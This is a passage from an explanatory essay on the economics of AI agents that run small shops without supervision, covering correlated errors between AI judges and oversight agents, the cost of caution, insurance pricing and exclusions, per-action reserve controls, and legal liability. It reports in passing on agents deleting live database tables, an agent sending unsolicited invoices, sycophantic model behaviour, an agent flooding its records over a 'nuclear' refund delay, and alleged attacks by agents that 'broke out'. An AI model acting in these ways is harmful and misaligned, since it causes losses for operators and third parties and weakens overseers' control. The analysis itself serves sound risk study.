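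Checking an agent with a model from a different company helps, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company. It was also greater for more accurate models, even from different companies, so better models may not make better checks on each other. When one model graded others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer itself.

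These were exam questions and the models are now old, but newer work on grading points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. With n judges and an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

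Adding more judges soon stops helping. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. If ten copies of one model had a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth about 1.2 independent judges.

A different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. Shared training may be the reason. Alternatively, the human graders, whose marks served as the correct answers, may have followed unwritten conventions. In that case, some of these "errors" would not be blind spots.

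The checker also needs independent information. Andon Labs runs oversight agents alongside its vending agents to look for obvious misbehaviour. To save money, it has each one read only a short stretch of messages, so the overseer often can't tell whether the vending agent is telling the truth. A simple program that compares a supplier's bank details with the last ten invoices would probably protect an operator better. The program can also fail, but a persuasive letter wouldn't change its result.

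### The cost of caution

Every check also blocks some good decisions, and how many the shop can afford depends on how much it loses on each refused sale. The 50-cent margin understates that loss because it is what remains after rent and wages, which the shop owes whether or not it makes the sale. If the shop refuses to sell a $20 candle that it bought for $12, it loses the full $8.

Preventing one $3,000 error is therefore worth 375 refused candle sales, or roughly one a day for an agent that makes this error about once a year. With a $200 cap, preventing an error is worth only 25 refused sales, so the operator can let the agent be much less cautious. The cost of refusing is somewhat higher than these figures assume, because a refused customer may not return, and a halted order can leave the shop with nothing to sell.

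A cautious agent may also ask for help often, which takes up someone's time. Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra made 21 requests in the trial of online businesses, or about 1.3 a day for each business. At that rate, a business would get 39 requests a month. If someone paid $20 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, the help would cost nearly $200 a month, about two-fifths of the invented shop's profit. The rate might well fall once a business had opened its accounts and signed up for the services it needed.

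Waiting for an answer can also cause trouble. At one Andon Labs deployment, staff processed refunds by hand and for a while didn't respond to requests. The agent in charge began calling the delay a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with useless notes and tasks.

An agent can ask people for help and still run a business unsupervised. A clerk who restocks a shelf or an engineer who repairs the checkout isn't judging the agent's decisions. The business becomes supervised again when a decision has to wait for a person's approval. This happened when a reviewer at Andon Labs blocked an agent's email asking MIT to license its algorithms to a vending business. The business is also supervised again if a frozen card stops all purchases until a person unfreezes it.

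An occasional request of this kind may not matter much. An owner could test this by leaving every request unanswered for a month, with the software treating no answer as a refusal. If the shop still makes money, it can run unsupervised within its limits. If it runs out of stock or loses its customers, the person who normally answers is part of its management, and their pay belongs in its costs.

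## Can insurance make rare large losses bearable?

Insurance can protect a shop from a rare large loss if the shop earns clearly more than its agent's errors cost. The owner pays a regular premium, and the insurer pays if the loss happens. If the agent makes errors too often, the premium costs more than the shop earns. Insurance also works badly when many agents fail at once. Many current policies exclude AI errors or don't mention them.

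### How pooling turns a loss into a premium

Suppose the invented shop's agent makes the $3,000 error once in 12,000 decisions, or about once a year on average. In a given year the shop has a 37% chance of no errors, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more, so its owner can't budget for them.

An insurer that covers n such shops expects n errors a year. If the shops err independently, the actual number typically differs from n by about √n, which is 10% of n for 100 shops and 1% for 10,000. With 10,000 shops, the insurer can be fairly sure that claims will cost close to $250 per shop per month.

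The insurer also has to pay staff, hold capital for bad years and make a profit. If these take 40% of each premium, the premium is

expected loss / (1 − 0.4) = $250 / 0.6 = $417 a month

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula of this kind for AI agents. The formula multiplies the expected loss by further factors for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers claim at once.

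Before errors, the shop earns $500 a month:

| Error rate per decision | Expected loss per month | Monthly premium | Left for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | $500 | $833 | −$333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $300 | $500 | $0 |
| 1 in 12,000 | $250 | $417 | $83 |
| 1 in 24,000 | $125 | $208 | $292 |
| 1 in 60,000 | $50 | $83 | $417 |

The premium exceeds the margin if the agent errs more than once in 10,000 decisions. Without insurance, the shop broke even at one error in 6,000. An insured shop therefore needs a more reliable agent to break even, but the error can no longer ruin it.

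An owner with savings may do better without insurance. At 1 error in 12,000 decisions, the owner pays $167 a month toward the insurer's costs and profit. The owner could instead add $11,800 to the shop's $2,000, which would reduce the chance of ruin to 5% under the earlier ruin formula. If that money could earn 10% a year elsewhere, setting it aside costs about $98 a month. An owner could also insure only the part of each loss above $1,000, which lowers the premium to $278.

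A company that operates 1,000 of these shops can pool its own losses. It expects about 1,000 errors a year, costing $3 million, and the total will usually be within about 6% of that. The shops earn $6 million before errors, so the company can pay for the errors out of income and save the $2 million a year that an insurer would keep. But the 6% range assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because the company's agents probably all run on the same model.

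### What defeats pooling

In the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, losses average $3,000, but about 1 in 120 exceeds $30,000. Insurers protect themselves from such losses by limiting how much they pay for each one. A $30,000 limit reduces the insurer's average payment by only 9%, to about $2,730. But when a loss exceeds the limit, the shop has to pay the excess, which averages $33,000. If the tail is even heavier, so that the chance of a loss exceeding x falls only in proportion to 1/x, the average loss is infinite. No premium is then high enough, and pooling fails completely.

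**Correlated failure.** Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for this. Let q be the chance of a failure that affects every customer in a given month. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a month with a common failure − average loss in an ordinary month)²

Suppose that once every ten years, on average, a flaw in the model costs every shop $3,000 in the same month. Then q is 1/120, and the average loss per shop is $3,000 in such a month and $250 in an ordinary one. The standard deviation of the average loss is about $250 per shop, as large as the ordinary loss, and adding more shops doesn't reduce it.

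With 10,000 shops, the insurer would owe $30 million in the bad month and could cover $2.5 million of it from that month's premiums. Holding the other $27.5 million in reserve costs about $23 per shop per month if investors expect 10% a year. The bad months also add $23 to each shop's expected monthly loss. The premium therefore rises from $417 to at least $463, and the shop keeps at most $37.

Such a failure can happen without an attack. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A similar update could make thousands of AI shopkeepers more generous with discounts in the same week. Trout and colleagues point out that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps during an outage, but it can't recover payments that an agent has already sent.

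Insurers have little claims history for AI agents. To know the error rate to within 10%, an insurer needs records of about 400 errors. With 1,000 shops that each make one error a year, collecting these takes about five months, but with 100 shops it takes four years. Over four years, the operators will have replaced the model several times.

Insurers have managed with little data before. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, and a later study found this roughly right. A government report from the same period gave a figure of 1 in 20,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers of AI agents should rely on tests and staged attacks until they have enough claims data.

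Insurance can make operators less careful. Suppose a better model costs $100 a month more and halves the error rate from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 24,000. An uninsured owner would buy it, because it saves $125 a month in expected losses. An owner who pays a fixed premium gains nothing from it and would probably choose the cheaper model, which doubles the insurer's expected payouts. Making the owner pay the first $1,000 of each loss isn't enough, because the better model then saves the owner only $42 a month.

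The insurer can charge careful owners less. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, according to Trout and colleagues, and a 25% discount on $417 would just cover the cost of the better model. But the insurer then has to check which model the shop uses.

Charging everyone the same premium also drives away the owners with the most reliable agents. An owner whose agent errs once in 60,000 decisions would pay $417 for cover worth $83. If such owners leave, the insurer pays out more per remaining customer on average and has to raise the premium again.

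### The case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

The report by Trout and colleagues, published in July 2026, had contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC sets standards for AI agents, audits them and insures them.

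The report argues that the worst AI incidents are growing more severe. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, saying that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Several wrongful death lawsuits could each settle for millions, according to the report.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the worst incident on record tends to get worse as incidents become more common, even if the typical incident stays the same. AIUC itself estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Under the heavy-tailed distribution above, four times as many incidents would make the largest about twice as large. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is far bigger, but one figure comes from a ruling and the other from an unproven claim,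 and the Google case involves a search feature rather than an agent.

AIUC also estimates that usage grew much faster than incidents, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. It cautions that the data are noisy. If both trends are real, an insurer would see fewer claims per agent, but the largest claims would be larger, making it harder to estimate how much capital the insurer needs.

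More than 80% of deployments depend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This figure covers the business market for access to models, so the share may differ among agents that run shops. Even so, an insurer would probably struggle to build a pool of customers who don't share a model.

Insurers already carry much of this risk without charging for it. According to the report, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from existing policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

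The report forecasts that large companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, compared with up to $50 million today. This depends on insurers sharing incident data and agreeing on standards, which they were slow to do for cyber insurance. AIUC would benefit from both. Limits that high matter to companies with thousands of agents, but a small shop has more use for a cheap policy that pays a $3,000 claim.

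### Pricing each action against a reserve

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes software that prices each risky action before the agent can take it. The agent never holds the passwords to the bank account or database. It can only propose actions, and the software handles each one in three steps:

1. **Quote.** The software sorts the action into one of seven classes, from reading data to making a commitment to an outsider. For risky classes, it sets a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of the extra loss compared with a safe alternative such as drafting the refund for a person to approve.
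2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a permit for that one action. Otherwise it substitutes the safe alternative or asks a person.
3. **Commit.** The permit works only if nothing relevant has changed since the quote.

The software doesn't return the reserve when an action turns out well, so the budget runs down even without errors.

Chen tested this on a simulated refund desk with five scenarios, including a routine return and a suspected fraud. The losses include the cost of wrongly refusing a customer, so blocking every action would still cause losses. "Authority" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the software allowed, with riskier actions counting for more.

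| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |

With a budget of 700, the agent could do slightly more than under the fixed cap, at about half the loss.

In a live test, three models worked on a real database. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs, because every harmful action exceeded the budget. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models each deleted a table that was still in use in five out of five runs, and the third did so in two out of five. An insurer would therefore want to know which model a customer uses, even if the controls are the same.

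A dishonest customer could easily exploit the first version, which blocked a $500 refund but allowed ten $50 coupons because each coupon was too small to need a reserve. Chen's revised version adds up payments to the same customer within a period and blocks both.

Chen's classes also cover actions that ordinary spending limits miss. An email to a customer counts as a commitment to an outsider, so the software would have to price it or refer it to a person. In an unsupervised shop, nobody would answer the referral, and the agent might be unable to email its customers for the rest of the month.

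This scheme works more like a spending limit that dangerous actions use up faster than like insurance, and despite the title, no insurer pays anyone. It depends on setting the reserves correctly. To guarantee with 95% confidence that a month's losses stay within its reserves, the software divides the allowed 5% chance of a shortfall among all the actions it prices. If the shop makes 20 dangerous decisions a month, each reserve has to be large enough 99.75% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming that takes 1,200 such decisions, or five years of one shop's trading.

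### Estimating losses from an agent's records

Xu and colleagues analyze a trace, the record of an agent's actions and messages during a task. Their software labels each action, for example as reading, writing, deleting or paying. It then scores the action on how far its effects could spread, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly the agent caused it. It multiplies this score by how irreversible the action is, so an action that only reads data adds no risk.

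The software combines these scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the insurer's expected payment:

chance of a claim × share attributable to the agent × share the insurer pays × average covered loss

The invented shop has about a 1/12 chance of a $3,000 error in a month. If the agent is fully responsible, the owner pays the first $1,000, and the insurer pays 90% of the rest, the insurer's expected monthly payment is 1/12 × 1 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $150.

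In a simulated set of 25,000 tasks, pricing by product alone missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Using the traces reduced the error to $569. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, the software also paused 18.8% of tasks for review, which reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers paused 51.3% of tasks to give the same protection.

Even with accurate prices, the simulated insurer had to add an extra charge for the worst cases to its premiums to stay solvent. The largest charge tested raised its chance of covering claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

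The dollar figures are much less certain than they look. No records of real claims exist, so Xu and colleagues used fixed rules to assign a loss to each trace, and the $569 measures how well the prices match those same rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels, which supports the rules but doesn't confirm the amounts. The underlying risk score is also weak. It is higher for a failed task than for a successful one about 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Xu and colleagues accept that their results can help compare policies but can't set premiums.

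They also limit the method to agents with a narrow role, fixed permissions and many comparable records. An agent that answers refund requests might qualify, but one that chooses stock, hires staff and signs leases probably wouldn't unless the insurer priced each job separately.

### Policies on sale and what they exclude

Businesses can already buy AI insurance. Armilla AI, an insurance agency backed by Lloyd's, sells liability cover of up to $25 million and includes an independent assessment of the customer's AI system. HSB, a subsidiary of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. According to Agent Insured, a website about this market, the policy covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. It could help if an agent's mistake injures a customer, but it probably wouldn't reimburse a shop that paid a fake supplier.

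Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that another startup, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that can block bad decisions has less reason to worry about careless customers.

Ordinary business policies, by contrast, are starting to exclude generative AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The exclusions define generative AI to include any system that learns from data and can create text, which covers every agent that runs on a language model. If an agent wrongly labelled a nut bar as nut-free, an insurer that used the exclusion could refuse to cover the injured customer's claim. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for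 AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most clients haven't checked theirs.

If a policy doesn't mention AI, the business may have to argue after a loss about what the policy means. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes this as the situation with most insurers.

Cyber insurance may not cover some of the large losses an AI agent causes. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies rather than excluding AI. But these policies usually require a security breach, and some insurers may not count an agent's costly decision as a breach if the agent was working as designed. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer is an example, since nobody hacked the agent and it used only the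 access its owner had given it.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, because these could affect many customers at once. The exclusion protects the insurer but would remove much of what a shop owner wants to insure. It may be impossible to tell whether the model or the shop's own setup caused an error. Insurers also avoid covering deliberate acts, so they might refuse a claim over something like Quinn's unsolicited invoices, even if the operator knew nothing about them.

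Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies and exclusions. They found that insurers specialise, some in false outputs and others in copyright or deepfakes. They based the comparison on what insurers say publicly, and they warn that the contracts may cover less.

### Who is legally responsible for an agent's acts

Nobody can sue an agent, so anyone it harms has to claim against a person or a company. An Air Canada customer relied on an incorrect description of the refund rules from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. According to Insure Your Agent, a website about agent insurance, a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had said. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision,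 but the tribunal's reasoning would apply easily to a shop's agent.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts and regulators are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies. In California, a law called AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. Y Combinator's *Klaimee*, a page promoting a startup that insures agents, overstates the law by saying it makes businesses that use agents liable.

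In the European Union, new product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. They make it easier for consumers to claim for injury or damaged property. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would still have to rely on contract law.

It is less clear when a business can withdraw from a bad deal. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer whose chatbot offered to buy back a car. The dealer withdrew the offer because the price was too high. In many legal systems, a buyer can't enforce a price that they must have known was a mistake. This rule would probably protect a shop whose agent sold a Cybertruck for $1, but it would help less with a 25% discount, which looks like an ordinary promotion.

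The operator may try to recover its loss from the model's developer. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that the developer will reply that the operator set the agent up badly. Developers' contracts also often exclude liability for indirect losses, as Xu and colleagues note. A small operator would therefore probably bear most of the loss.

A developer can also face claims over its own agents. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that 700 of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that in such cases the victim pays for the cleanup. The victim may wait years to get the money back, if it ever does.

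### When the business can't pay

A ruling against a business is worth little if the business has no money. Most companies have limited liability, so the owners can lose what they put in but don't usually have to pay the company's debts.

Suppose an agent causes $30,000 of harm to customers once in 60,000 decisions. That averages $500 a month, which is all the invented shop earns before errors, so the shop creates no net value. But if the company has only $2,000, the owner can't lose more than that. The owner's losses then average about $33 a month, so the shop looks very profitable to the owner, while customers bear the other $467.

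An operator with many agents could put each one in a separate company that holds $2,000, so that no company has to pay another's debts. Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts when it exists mainly to avoid them, but suing over a few thousand dollars is rarely worth the cost.

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this problem. With the same 40% for costs and profit, an insurer would charge $833 a month to cover the harm, and few owners would pay that to avoid a cost of $33. A government could require the insurance, as most do for drivers. The owner would then be paying for the harm the agent causes, and the shop would have to close unless the agent became much safer.
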